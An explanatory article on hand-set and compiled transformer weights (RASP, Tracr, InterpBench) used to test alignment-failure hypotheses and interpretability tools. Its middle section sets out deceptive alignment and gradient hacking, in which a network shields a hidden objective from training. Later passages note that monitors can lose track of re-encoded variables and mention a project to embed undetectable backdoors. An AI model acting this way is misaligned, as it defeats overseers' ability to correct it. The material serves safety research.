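# Hand-written transformer weights as tests of alignment failure hypotheses

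## What it means to set a transformer's weights by hand

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and, in its most common use, predicts the next one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. What a transformer computes depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. A toy model may have a few dozen weights, while a commercial model has billions.

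A training procedure usually finds a transformer's weights, but the architecture doesn't require this. A person can choose them one at a time, or write a program and let a compiler work them out, and the network then runs just as a trained one would. AI safety researchers have used hand-set weights to make some of the failures they fear concrete. If a transformer could deceive its trainers or shield itself from training, then some setting of its weights would produce that behavior, and a researcher can try to write that setting down.

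### The parts

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every later layer reads from and adds to. Layers can't overwrite the stream, so to remove an old value, a designer has to make a layer add its negative, or add something so large that the old value no longer matters. *The Art of Transformer Programming* (Leviathan, 2022), a book of small programs in hand-set weights, uses both methods.

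Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three matrices to get three vectors, called the query, key and value. It then scores each position it may read from by taking the dot product of the current position's query with that position's key, which means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. The head averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the stream at the current position.

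The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. These steps are enough to compute simple logic. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, then max(0, a+b) − max(0, a+b−1) equals 1 whenever at least one of them is 1, so two hidden units can compute "or". After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score for every possible next token.

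Most transformers also apply layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer so that its entries have mean zero and a fixed spread. This helps training but makes weights harder to set by hand. Leviathan points out that in two dimensions it maps every vector to one of two points, which is why the book's smallest program, a 72-parameter network that prints "Hello World!", needs three dimensions.

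The tutorial *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* builds a transformer to continue the sequence aabaabaab, and its writer chose every weight in an evening. The model's residual stream has eight entries per position, of which five mark the position, two mark the token, and one is scratch space. A single attention head gives equal weight to the current token and the one before it. The head's value is +1 for an a and −1 for a b. Two a's average to 1, and an a with a b averages to 0, so the output matrix only has to map 1 to b and 0 to a.

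Training, by contrast, starts from random weights and uses a loss function to measure how wrong the network's predictions are. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct next token. Calculus gives the rate ∂L/∂w at which the loss L would rise if a weight w increased slightly, and the gradient is the list of these rates for all the weights. Gradient descent reduces the loss by changing every weight slightly, from w to w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is the step size, and repeating this many thousands of times.

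### Representability, learnability and persistence

A mechanism is representable if some setting of a transformer's weights carries it out. A single working network is enough to prove this. Failing to build one is much weaker evidence against representability, since the designer may have missed a way to do it.

Learnability is about whether ordinary training, from a random start, arrives at such a setting. Leviathan distinguishes how a transformer could run a program from how a particular trained model does run it, and predicts that an optimiser would be unlikely to find some of the book's constructions. Even where training finds the same function, it need not find the same weights. For example, rotating the residual stream and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match changes the weights but leaves the outputs identical. A designer picks the version in which every entry has a name, but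 nothing in ordinary training favours it. Design and training can also be combined. For a network that memorises a lookup table, Leviathan sets the attention pattern by hand and finds the token vectors with a small optimisation run.

Persistence is whether a mechanism already in the weights is still there, and still works, after further training. The answers to the other two questions don't settle this. Training might never find a mechanism that would be quite stable once in place, and it might erase a hand-designed mechanism within a few steps.

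A mechanism can persist through training for two reasons that are easy to confuse. First, it may receive no gradient. If the loss does not depend on a weight w, for example, gradient descent leaves w at its starting value, whether that is 3, 5 or −40. Second, the mechanism may sit at a stable minimum. If the loss is (w − 3)², the gradient at w = 3 is also zero, but if w is changed to 3.1, the gradient becomes 0.2 and gradient descent moves w back toward 3.

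Many training set-ups add a small penalty on large weights, such as 0.01w², which affects the two cases differently. The weight at the stable minimum settles at 3/1.01, or about 2.97, so the mechanism barely changes. The weight without a gradient has nothing to oppose the penalty and shrinks towards zero. Random noise also makes the weight without a gradient drift, while the other returns to its minimum. Both kinds of protection hold only for the loss and data that produced them, so fine-tuning on a new task can end either one.

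### Why sharp attention gets little training signal

Hand designers nearly always want a head to read from exactly one position. Softmax blends several positions, so they multiply the queries by a large number until one weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. Leviathan calls this attention hardening, and the usual multiplier in the book is 1,000,000. The aab tutorial uses 1,024.

Suppose a head's query matches one token out of ten. If the match scores β and the other nine tokens score 0, the match gets the weight p = e^β/(e^β + 9). The sensitivity of that weight to the match's score is dp/dβ = p(1 − p), a special case of the softmax derivative in *LASER* (Duvvuri and Dhillon, 2024).

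| Score of the match, β | Weight on the match, p | Sensitivity, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |

At β = 2, more than half of the head's output comes from the wrong tokens. At β = 10, almost none of it does, but the gradient that reaches the head's scores during training has fallen about 600-fold. At β = 1,000,000, the gradient is so small that a computer rounds it to zero.

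Machine learning researchers mostly regard this as a nuisance. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by the square root of the key length because they suspected that large scores would leave the softmax with "extremely small gradients". *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) covers the extreme case, in which one score dominates and the gradient vanishes for every token. The problem also occurs to some degree in ordinary models. While training a language model with 2.2 billion parameters, Duvvuri and Dhillon found that about 80% of attention weights were below one in a thousand and about 20% were below one in ten million. The first figure is less striking than the second, because the average weight in a context of a thousand tokens is already one in a thousand.

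Only part of a sharp attention head persists through training. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) identifies the query and key matrices, which produce the attention scores, as the weights that lose their gradient. The value matrix still gets a full signal from the token the head has selected, so training can change what the head copies while leaving where it copies from unchanged. That choice of token persists because it gets little gradient, so a head locked onto the wrong token gets as little correction as one locked onto the right token.

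Even this protection is unreliable, for two reasons. First, Adam, the optimiser that Vaswani and colleagues used, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's recent gradient sizes, so a tiny but steady gradient can still produce a normal step. Second, large multipliers protect a head only when one token gets nearly all the attention. In the aab network two tokens tie at 0.5 each, where p(1 − p) is at its maximum, and the large multiplier makes the design fragile. A change of 1% in one entry of the key matrix, multiplied by 1,024 and divided by the square root of eight, shifts a score by about 3.6 and changes the split from 50–50 to roughly 97–3.

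### The failures at issue

Most of the vocabulary for hypothesised alignment failures comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not search, so it is not an optimiser. A trained network that runs such a search is a mesa-optimiser. Its objective is whatever happened to do well in training, which may differ from the training objective. Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to pursue doors or red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door.

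A mesa-optimiser is deceptively aligned if its objective differs from the training objective and it performs well in training in order to keep its own. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this: the objective must extend across weight updates, the network must model the fact that training is selecting it for a different objective, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. In their example, an agent on a grid is rewarded in training for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B. It has two training episodes, followed by three without updates. If it goes to B in the first episode, training corrects it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes and then switches, it reaches B three times. They argue that once a network's behaviour in training is fully cooperative, its hidden objective hardly affects its outputs. Little selection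 pressure then acts on the objective, so it may "crystallize" (persist without a gradient, in the terms used above), apart from random drift and any pressure towards simplicity.

A footnote in the same paper suggests that a deceptive mesa-optimiser might arrange for its performance to break down if its objective changed, so that gradient descent would leave the objective alone. Hubinger's later post *Gradient hacking* defines the idea as acting on purpose in ways that make gradient descent update the network in a particular direction. The network would then persist at something like a stable minimum that it had built for itself. Whether any network could do this is disputed, and Conjecture's *gradient hacking is extremely difficult* describes failed attempts to construct toy cases by hand.

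Hubinger and colleagues called their own analysis of deception speculative. A clear example would be hard to find among trained networks, because a deceptively aligned network by definition behaves well while its trainers are watching, and a researcher who suspected one would have no known answer to check against. Building an example avoids both problems. The builder knows what the mechanism is and where it is, can check that it works, and can then train the network further to see what happens to the mechanism. The builder also has to make vague terms precise, since "makes itself brittle" has to become particular numbers in particular matrices.

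A known mechanism is useful for checking the tools of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. A commenter on *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, an early LessWrong forum post about hand-set transformers, gave an example from image recognition. The researcher Chris Olah had used such tools to identify certain neurons as curve detectors, and he tested this by replacing them with handwritten ones. The tools gave qualitatively similar results on both sets, and the handwritten neurons recovered about 60% of the accuracy that the network lost when the originals were deleted. The diagnosis was therefore substantially right, and the remaining 40% is a fair measure of how much a simplified handwritten version can leave out.

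### Early attempts on LessWrong

That post and a shorter announcement, *Teaser*, came from a forum member writing as MadHatter, who had worked on the idea in spare time for about a year and a half. Without gradient descent, MadHatter had produced English-to-French translation on a toy corpus of about 150 sentences, a grammaticality classifier tested on a couple of hundred sentences, and a crude detector of positive and negative sentiment. The sentiment detector was a recurrent network, an older design that is notoriously hard to train. MadHatter chose it because it is simpler to understand, and its drawbacks matter only when training by gradient descent.

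The method was to give each direction in the residual stream a name, such as "noun" or "adjective", and to write matrices as rules connecting the names. One head in the grammar checker marks an adjective as "licensed" if it modifies a noun. In "She saw a red apple", the query from "red" matches the key from "apple", and the head copies the mark across. In "She saw a red", there is no noun to match. According to the post, "red" then receives nothing, but the scores it lists would make "red" one-third licensed. Softmax weights must sum to one, so with no match the head would spread its attention evenly over all six tokens, two of which carry the mark. The position terms, which the post omits from the example as unnecessary, presumably send that attention somewhere harmless in the real program. This small slip is typical of what makes the work hard, because a head always attends to something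 and the designer has to make that attention harmless when nothing matches.

MadHatter hoped that knowing a language model "in excruciating detail" would help people predict its misunderstandings, and thought the results could scale up drastically with more time. One reader objected that linguists had spent decades writing grammar rules by hand before the field concluded that some learning from data was necessary, and that putting the rules into weight matrices would not solve the problem. The objection looks right for full-scale language models. It is weaker against small networks built to test one mechanism, and others were already making those less tedious to build. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) describes RASP as a programming language that can be compiled into transformer weights, which a compiler named Tracr later did. MadHatter also proposed starting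 ordinary training from hand-set weights plus some noise, but had not had time to try it.

The most useful warning came in a comment under *Teaser*. The commenter had once hand-coded a network that played optimally in a gridworld, a simple game in which an agent moves between squares to collect rewards. Such networks often estimate a Q-value for each action, meaning the total future reward to expect after taking it, and choose the action with the highest estimate. When the commenter trained a network on the same problem, gradient descent found a very different algorithm. This was partly because the commenter had only required the right action to have the highest Q-value, and had often left the values nearly equal. The loss rewarded accurate Q-values, so the trained network spread them further apart, although this didn't change the best way to play.

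The hand-coded policy was therefore perfect by the designer's standard, but its loss could still be reduced. If the commenter had then trained it, the gradient would not have been zero, and the careful near-ties would have been among the first things to change. The advice to MadHatter was to examine a trained network to see whether it used a similar algorithm at all.

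## Tracr: programs compiled into weights, then compressed by training

In the cases so far, a person worked out every matrix. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, derives the matrices from a short program in the RASP language. Its developers also used gradient descent to compress two compiled models into fewer dimensions, then checked the results to see how much of the original design remained.

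### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, in *Thinking Like Transformers*. Theorists had long used finite-state machines to reason about recurrent networks, but they had no counterpart for transformers. Every RASP instruction corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. A working RASP program therefore shows that a transformer can represent the task, and gives an upper bound on the layers and heads needed.

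RASP has two kinds of variable. A sequence operation holds one value for each position in the input. For the input "hello", the built-in operation `tokens` holds [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` holds [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. A selector is a square table of true and false entries that records which positions each position will read from.

The instructions correspond to the two kinds of transformer layer. Elementwise instructions correspond to MLP layers. They compute a new value at each position from the values already there, so `3*indices` gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12] on "hello". The instructions `select` and `aggregate` together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares values for every pair of positions and marks the pairs for which the comparison holds. `aggregate` then gives each position the average of a sequence over the positions marked for it. For example, a position that selects the first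 two entries of [10, 20, 30] receives 15.

To reverse a word, each position i selects position length − 1 − i and copies the token it finds there. RASP has a built-in `length`, but a transformer's input doesn't contain it, so the network needs an attention head to compute it. That head attends equally to all positions and averages a value that is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else. On a three-letter word the average is 1/3, and an elementwise step inverts it to get 3. Reversal therefore takes two layers. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers with only one layer, average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1%.

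A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, and programmers have to find a parallel method instead. Later compilers such as ALTA and Loom do allow loops. A Python tutorial, also called *Thinking Like Transformers*, shows a parallel method for addition. In 683 + 345, the columns add up to 9, 12 and 8. A column that reaches 10 sends a carry to its left, and a column at exactly 9 sends one only if it receives one. The program marks columns at 9 as undecided, then in a single step gives each the carry decision of the nearest decided column to its right. The program needs six layers, or up to twice as many in standard RASP, because the tutorial's version adds up the selected values where RASP averages them.

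Weiss and colleagues could work out a network's shape from a program, but they left the derivation of actual weights to others.

### From program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) filled that gap with *Tracr*. Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
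```

Tracr turns a program like this into weights in six steps.

1. It draws a graph of which variables depend on which. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and `indices`.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are. With at most three tokens, for example, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The list may include values that never occur, but it never misses one that does.
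3. It translates each node of the graph separately. Elementwise instructions become MLPs, which act as lookup tables for categories and as piecewise linear approximations for numbers. A selector becomes a head's query and key matrices, and the matching `aggregate` becomes its value and output matrices.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers, so that every block comes after the ones it depends on. Finding the smallest arrangement is a hard optimisation problem, and Tracr uses rules of thumb. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the resulting networks often have more layers than they need.
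5. It builds the residual stream by giving each variable its own dimensions, at right angles to everyone else's. No other variable uses those dimensions at any layer.
6. It merges blocks that run in parallel and writes out the final weight matrices.

Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft until the last step. DeepMind describes Craft as a small linear algebra library with named dimensions. MadHatter's hand-set grammar checker used named directions similarly.

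A Tracr variable is either categorical or numerical. A categorical variable is one-hot encoded, meaning it has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for its current value and 0s elsewhere. A numerical variable has a single dimension whose magnitude is the value. If positions run from 0 to 4, position 2 is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) as a categorical variable and 2 as a numerical one. Tracr's attention heads can only compare categorical variables, so any variable that determines where a head attends must be one-hot.

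Tracr also handles the problem that MadHatter's grammar checker ran into, where a head with no match still has to attend to something. It puts a start token in front of every input and usually gives it a raw score of 1/2, while selected tokens get 1 and unselected tokens get 0. It then multiplies all the scores by 100, so the start token gets nearly all of the attention when a head selects no tokens and a negligible share otherwise.

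Compiled models have no layer normalisation. They store the value of a numerical variable such as `frac_prevs` as a magnitude in the residual stream, and normalisation would rescale it by an amount that depended on everything else in the stream.

### The counting program, layer by layer

Lindner and colleagues trace the program on the input x, a, c, x. The compiled model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, as one-hot codes for token and position plus a constant 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The program needs only two layers, but the network has four because its layers alternate between attention and MLP and have to start with attention.

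| Layer | What it writes | start | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | token and position | start | x, 0 | a, 1 | c, 2 | x, 3 |
| Attention 1 | nothing | | | | | |
| MLP 1 | `is_x` | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2 | `frac_prevs` | | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | nothing | | | | | |

The first MLP looks up each token and writes a 1 into the `is_x` dimension wherever the token is "x". The second attention layer computes the fraction. At the position of "c", the selector marks positions 0, 1 and 2. After scaling, those three score 100, the start token scores 50, and the later "x" scores 0. Softmax gives each of the first three a weight of 1/3 and gives the start token about 10⁻²² of that. The head's values at the three marked positions are their `is_x` entries, 1, 0 and 0, so the head outputs their average, 1/3. The last layer changes nothing, and the network's answer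 is in the `frac_prevs` dimension.

This is far easier to follow than a trained network, but it wastes dimensions. No layer uses the token codes after the first MLP, yet they still take up dimensions to the end of the network.

### Fourteen dimensions into six

Trained networks seem to use their dimensions much more efficiently. They can store more features than they have dimensions by representing features as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Before Tracr, most work on superposition had used networks of one or two layers that did very little computation. Lindner and colleagues wanted to study it in a network that ran a multi-step algorithm, so they compressed compiled models into a smaller residual stream.

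The compression step freezes every compiled weight and trains one new matrix, W, with D rows and d columns, where D is the original width of the residual stream and d is the compressed width. When a layer writes to the stream, W compresses its output from D numbers to d. When a layer reads from the stream, the transpose of W expands the d numbers back to D. All layers share the same W, so training the counting model at d = 6 adjusts only 84 numbers.

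The loss had two terms with equal weight. The output term measured how far the compressed model's answers were from the compiled model's. The layer term summed the squared differences between the two models' outputs at every layer, to make the compressed model carry out the same computation as the compiled model. Other weightings gave similar results. Each run took 300,000 training steps and one to four hours on two processor cores.

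The counting model could be compressed from 14 dimensions to about 6 with essentially no loss of performance, but it performed worse with fewer. Lindner and colleagues examined the learned W in a version with 8 dimensions. Multiplying W by its transpose gives a 14-by-14 table that shows how much of each original variable survives compression and how much leaks into the others. The code for the token "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept their own dimensions. The codes for "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, because the program never distinguishes those letters. The position codes overlapped, as earlier work on superposition would predict, because only one of them is active at a time. The code for "x" and `is_x` also shared some space, and they carry nearly the same information.

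For comparison, Lindner and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Unlike the trained W, PCA did not single out the variables the task depends on.

So far, training had discarded only what the program did not use, and a designer could still have read the counting model's main variables in the compressed network.

### Sorting, and a change of code

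The sorting model turned out differently. Its program takes a list of distinct numbers and counts, for each one, how many others are smaller. This count is the number's index in the sorted list. For the list 3, 1, 2, the counts are 2, 0 and 1. At each position, the program then selects the number whose count equals that position's index, so position 0 gets 1, position 1 gets 2, and position 2 gets 3.

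An attention head averages values, so it can't count directly. Tracr therefore makes each number attend equally to the start token and all smaller numbers, and gives the start token a value of 1 and the numbers a value of 0. If w numbers are smaller, the head outputs 1/(1 + w). For the number 3 in the example, the output is 1/3, which an MLP converts into the count, 2. The MLP writes this count, called `target_pos`, as a one-hot code so that a head in the next layer can compare it with the position codes.

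After compression, the model sorted with almost perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's stayed at about 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lindner and colleagues traced the gap to `target_pos`. The compiled model represents it with a set of one-hot dimensions, while the compressed model used only one dimension, which suggests that training had replaced the one-hot code with a numerical one.

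The explanation is probably incomplete. For a given query, a head's score is a linear function of the key. If the head had only one number to use, the highest score would always go to the largest or smallest `target_pos`, never to one in between. The compressed network presumably combines the number with something else in the stream, such as the token's value. Lindner and colleagues did not work out in detail how the new version operates.

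The result is important because the set-up strongly favoured the original mechanism. Training could not change the heads or the MLPs, and one of the two loss terms penalised any departure from the original layer outputs. Part of the mechanism still changed, although the function survived. A likely reason is that a clean one-hot code for five positions needs five directions, while encoding the position as a number needs only one. When dimensions are scarce, switching codes can free enough room to lower the total loss, even though it increases the layer-output term.

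An average agreement of 0.8 can hide a complete change in one variable if the rest agree closely. A monitor built to read the compiled model's one-hot dimensions to see where each number is going could fail on the compressed model, even though the two models' outputs are almost the same. If the compiled variable were a hidden objective instead of a list position, its designer could lose track of it in the same way.

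Even so, this was not a pure test of persistence, which would train a working network further. The compressed sorter had to learn W before it could sort well, and the lack of space forced some kind of change. Fine-tuning does not usually shrink the residual stream, so it may put less pressure on a one-hot code, but it usually trains far more of the weights. With only W trainable, the network could re-encode its variables but could not replace the plan of counting and then fetching, so the experiment can't show whether that plan would have survived ordinary fine-tuning.

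Lindner and colleagues called the sorting result a setback for adding compression to the compiler, because the compiler's labels no longer described the network exactly. They also saw it as a chance to learn which representations training prefers without reverse-engineering a whole model.

### What training finds when it starts from nothing

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) repeated the compression on programs for reversal and sorting, and compared the results with transformers of the same shape trained from scratch. It estimates how many features a network effectively uses. A sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into separate features, gives each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity. The effective number of features is e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Twelve equally active features count as 12, and a rarely active feature adds very little.

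The compressed models and the ones trained from scratch both ended up with about 12 features for reversal and 10 for sorting. The compiled reversal model had 45 dimensions, so most of its width was redundant. When the residual stream became narrower than the number of features, the networks dropped features instead of packing them more tightly, and performance eventually collapsed. The paper's explanation is that features can overlap only if most of them are inactive most of the time, and reversing or sorting a list uses them on every input. This doesn't fit well with the overlapping position codes in the counting model, but the paper used a different program and a slightly different compression method, and it describes its findings as exploratory.

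Two networks can use the same number of features but run different algorithms, and this probably happens with sorting. The RASP sorting program of Weiss and colleagues needs two layers, but they found that trained transformers with one layer sorted about as well. These averaged 99.0% accuracy, or 99.9% with twice as many heads, against 99.8% for transformers of the size the program predicts. The one-layer networks spread their attention fairly evenly over the whole input. Weiss and colleagues think the networks had learned a version of bucket sort, in which they count how often each symbol occurs and then work out, separately at each position, which symbol belongs there. This is possible because the alphabet is small. Unlike the compiled and compressed models, the trained networks apparently never fetch numbers from other positions.

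Training can find the designed method if the loss rewards it. In another experiment, Weiss and colleagues rewarded the network for matching the RASP program's attention patterns as well as for correct answers. On sorting and two harder counting tasks, the networks scored above 99% and appeared to use the intended patterns. The two-layer sort is therefore learnable in a loose sense, but training on correct answers alone does not favor it over other methods that give the same answers.

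For some tasks, ordinary training does produce a network that resembles a RASP program. When Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to count how often each token occurs, it closely matched their own solution. When the task was to reverse a sequence, the head that fetches the opposite token matched perfectly, but the network found the sequence's length differently. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as very large programs in a dialect of RASP, then removed every part that made little difference to the outputs. They accepted a simplified program if it gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

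This often worked for networks that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training. Huang and colleagues recovered short programs for finding the most common symbol, for copying, and for checking brackets by counting them. The method failed on networks that couldn't handle longer inputs, which suggests that their computations were more tangled. Compiled models therefore seem to resemble at least some small networks trained on formal tasks.

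### Same outputs, different insides

The sorting result matters more because output tests usually can't tell two mechanisms apart. Lžičař (2026) demonstrated a complete failure in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, using Tracr to compile two programs for the rule "the previous token is a and the current token is b". One applies the rule directly, and the other computes the two conditions separately and then combines them. The two programs agreed at all 98 output positions across all 30 sequences of a's and b's up to four tokens long.

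Interventions worked better. Lžičař switched off the pair of residual stream directions that the compiler had assigned to an intermediate variable, then measured how well different pairs of directions accounted for the change in outputs. The compiler's pair accounted for it almost exactly, while pairs belonging to other variables had relative errors of at least 0.67. But the best of 500 random pairs had errors of only 0.009 to 0.058, and at the last step of each program, all 500 did as well as the correct pair. The test also required knowing from the compiler which directions to switch off, and trained networks don't come with that information.

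Two networks can give the same output for every input but respond differently to changes in their weights, so they may not be equally robust. Lžičař's simplest example is addition modulo 5, where the answer goes back to 0 after 4. A network could store separate answer probabilities for each of the 25 input pairs, which can change in 100 independent ways, or apply one shared rule to all of them, which can change in only 4. Changing one stored entry affects only one sum, while changing the shared rule affects every sum. Lžičař cautions that this doesn't predict what training will do.

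Matching internal activity is not a complete safeguard either. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) tried to copy compiled algorithms into GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI language model. They fine-tuned it on a task and trained a linear map from its residual stream to the compiled model's stream, layer by layer, so that the language model would represent the same variables. On test data like the training data, the model scored 95.0% at addition, 99.2% at counting a letter, and 99.9% at checking whether several types of bracket balance. Noise in the copied part of the stream hurt performance much more than noise in random directions, so the model was using those variables.

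The bracket checker held up well on unfamiliar inputs, scoring 98.5% on sequences three times as long, against 88.6% for a model fine-tuned without layer matching. The counting score fell to 2.8% on longer sequences and 21.9% on sequences containing only the letter being counted, and the addition score fell to 0.9% on four-digit numbers. Some of these tests were beyond what the compiled programs could do, so not every failure shows that the model copied them badly. But a working letter counter should handle a sequence that contains only that letter. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model probably no longer represents the same variables on inputs far from its training data. Layer matching taught it to imitate the algorithm's intermediate steps on inputs like those it was trained on, but did not always teach it the algorithm.

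### Size, stability and realism

Compiled models grow quickly. Position codes alone take one dimension per position, so a 400-token input needs 400 dimensions just for them. Long inputs also cause numerical errors. *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes an attempt to build a transformer that computes SHA-2, a cryptographic hash function, as part of a scheme for hiding undetectable backdoors in language models. Beyond about 400 tokens, Tracr's output was too imprecise to distinguish ones from zeros. SHA-2 works on blocks of 512 bits, so the project dropped Tracr and went back to setting weights by hand. The imprecision may come from how heads count. A head that outputs 1/(1 + w) for a count of w gives 1/400 for 399 and 1/401 for 400, a difference of about six millionths.

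Tracr also rejects some valid RASP programs, including most that let a head select tokens meeting either of two conditions. Selecting tokens that meet both is possible in principle, because the compiler can add the two sets of scores, so that these tokens score 2 and all others score at most 1. The same sum fails for "either" because tokens that meet only one condition would score 1 while those that meet both score 2, and after multiplication by 100, softmax would give the lower-scoring group almost no weight. Lindner and colleagues prove that when the two conditions use separate variables, no choice of scores in a single head solves this, apart from some special cases. The programmer can get around it by storing every combination of values as a new variable, but combining a variable that has 20 values with one that has 30 takes 600 dimensions.

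Modern language models break several of Tracr's assumptions. Sah (2026) points out in *A CPU Inside an LLM* that they normalise the residual stream, omit the constant terms that Tracr's MLPs rely on, and encode position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding a position vector. Sah nevertheless compiled a calculator into two existing models without training. Normalisation can rescale the stream by a factor that varies more than 250-fold, so the calculator stores a known reference value beside each number. Normalisation scales both equally, so MLPs can recover the number from their ratio. Sah gave the calculator its own new dimensions, 1,140 of them in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, to avoid disturbing the language model. The two models scored 99.2% and 100% on six-digit addition, subtraction and multiplication, compared with 42% and 62% when the same models were instead fine-tuned on 12,800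 examples.

Sah's calculator is a compiled part inside a trained model. Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model. RASP maps inputs to definite outputs, whereas many circuits in real models only make some next tokens more likely and others less likely. The variables in compiled models also line up with the axes of the residual stream, which makes these models unusually easy to interpret.

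For these reasons, Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on a compiled model as "a minimum bar" for an interpretability tool, not as full validation. A tool might pass only because the variables are neatly separated. They also concede that some methods may depend on properties that only trained networks have, so failure on a compiled model would not always show that a tool is flawed. Later benchmarks such as InterpBench are meant to narrow the gap between compiled and ordinary trained models by training networks to keep a specified circuit.

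## InterpBench: networks trained to keep a specified circuit

Compiled networks differ from trained ones in that their variables are neatly separated and most of their weights and activations (the values a network computes as it runs) are zero. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to combine a known circuit with realistic weights by training new transformers to match Tracr's circuits.

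Hand-set weights can be easy to recognise. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a public puzzle in which Jane Street, a trading firm, released all the weights of a network and asked what the network did. The network is a plain stack of MLP-style layers, not a transformer. A student named Alex plotted the last layer and saw immediately that somebody had designed it, because every weight was an integer. The end of the network was also readable. It compares 16 numbers with 16 stored ones by computing max(0, v−x−1) − 2·max(0, v−x) + max(0, v−x+1), which for integers equals 1 if v = x and 0 otherwise.

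Working out the rest took days. Alex reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but automatic solvers still failed to solve it. He then noticed that the layer widths repeated 32 times, guessed that the network computed a hash function, and found by trial that it was MD5. He also discovered that it computed MD5 incorrectly for inputs longer than 32 characters. The designers had not intended this, so they did not know the mechanism exactly, although builders of hand-set networks usually assume that they do.

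Gupta and colleagues consider Tracr's networks not realistic enough even after compression, because parts of the network that were entirely zero stay zero. Rousell's *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation* describes a compiler that lets the programmer choose overlapping directions for features and encodes position by rotation, as modern language models do. This makes the weights more realistic, but a person still has to decide how the features overlap. Gupta and colleagues left such choices to gradient descent and specified only which part of the network should do what.

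### Interchange interventions

Training a network this way requires a loss that measures whether a given part carries a given variable. An interchange intervention tests this by running the network on one input, the base, while replacing some of its internal values with those it would have on another input, the source.

Suppose a program adds three numbers in two steps, first s = a + b and then s + c, and the designer wants a particular attention head to carry s.

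1. Run the program on the source (4, 5, 6) and record s, which is 9.
2. Run the program on the base (1, 2, 3), but replace s with 9. The program now outputs 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.
3. Do the same to the network: record the head's output on the source, then paste it in while the network runs on the base.
4. Compare the two answers.

If the network also answers 12, the head carries s, at least for this pair of inputs. If it still answers 6, the head's output makes no difference. If it answers 15, the head probably carries the sum of all three numbers. Testing without the swap can't separate these cases, because the network answers 6 in all of them.

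Atticus Geiger and colleagues had already turned this comparison into a training method. It selects pairs of inputs and a variable at random, then penalises any difference between the program's answer and the network's. But it never intervenes on the parts of the network that have no counterpart in the program.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three parts, only one of them in the circuit. The parts might output 3x, x and 2 − x, which always add up to the right answer. Swapping the 3x part also works: with a base of 1 and a source of 4, the network outputs 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, just as the program does. But swapping the part that outputs x gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, when the answer should still be 5 because that part is outside the circuit. The two parts outside the circuit both affect the output, and their effects cancel only when they get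 the same input.

The strict version of the method adds a penalty for this. It swaps a part outside the circuit and penalises any departure from the correct answer. The full loss is

L = w₁·L(interchange) + w₂·L(strictness) + w₃·L(behaviour),

where the behaviour term is the ordinary error with no swaps. The original procedure updated the weights for each term in turn, and a later version adds the terms together, which made training more stable. The later version also swaps a random selection of outside parts at once, each with a probability of one half. With only one swap at a time, two outside parts could act as backups for each other, and neither swap would reveal it.

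### The benchmark

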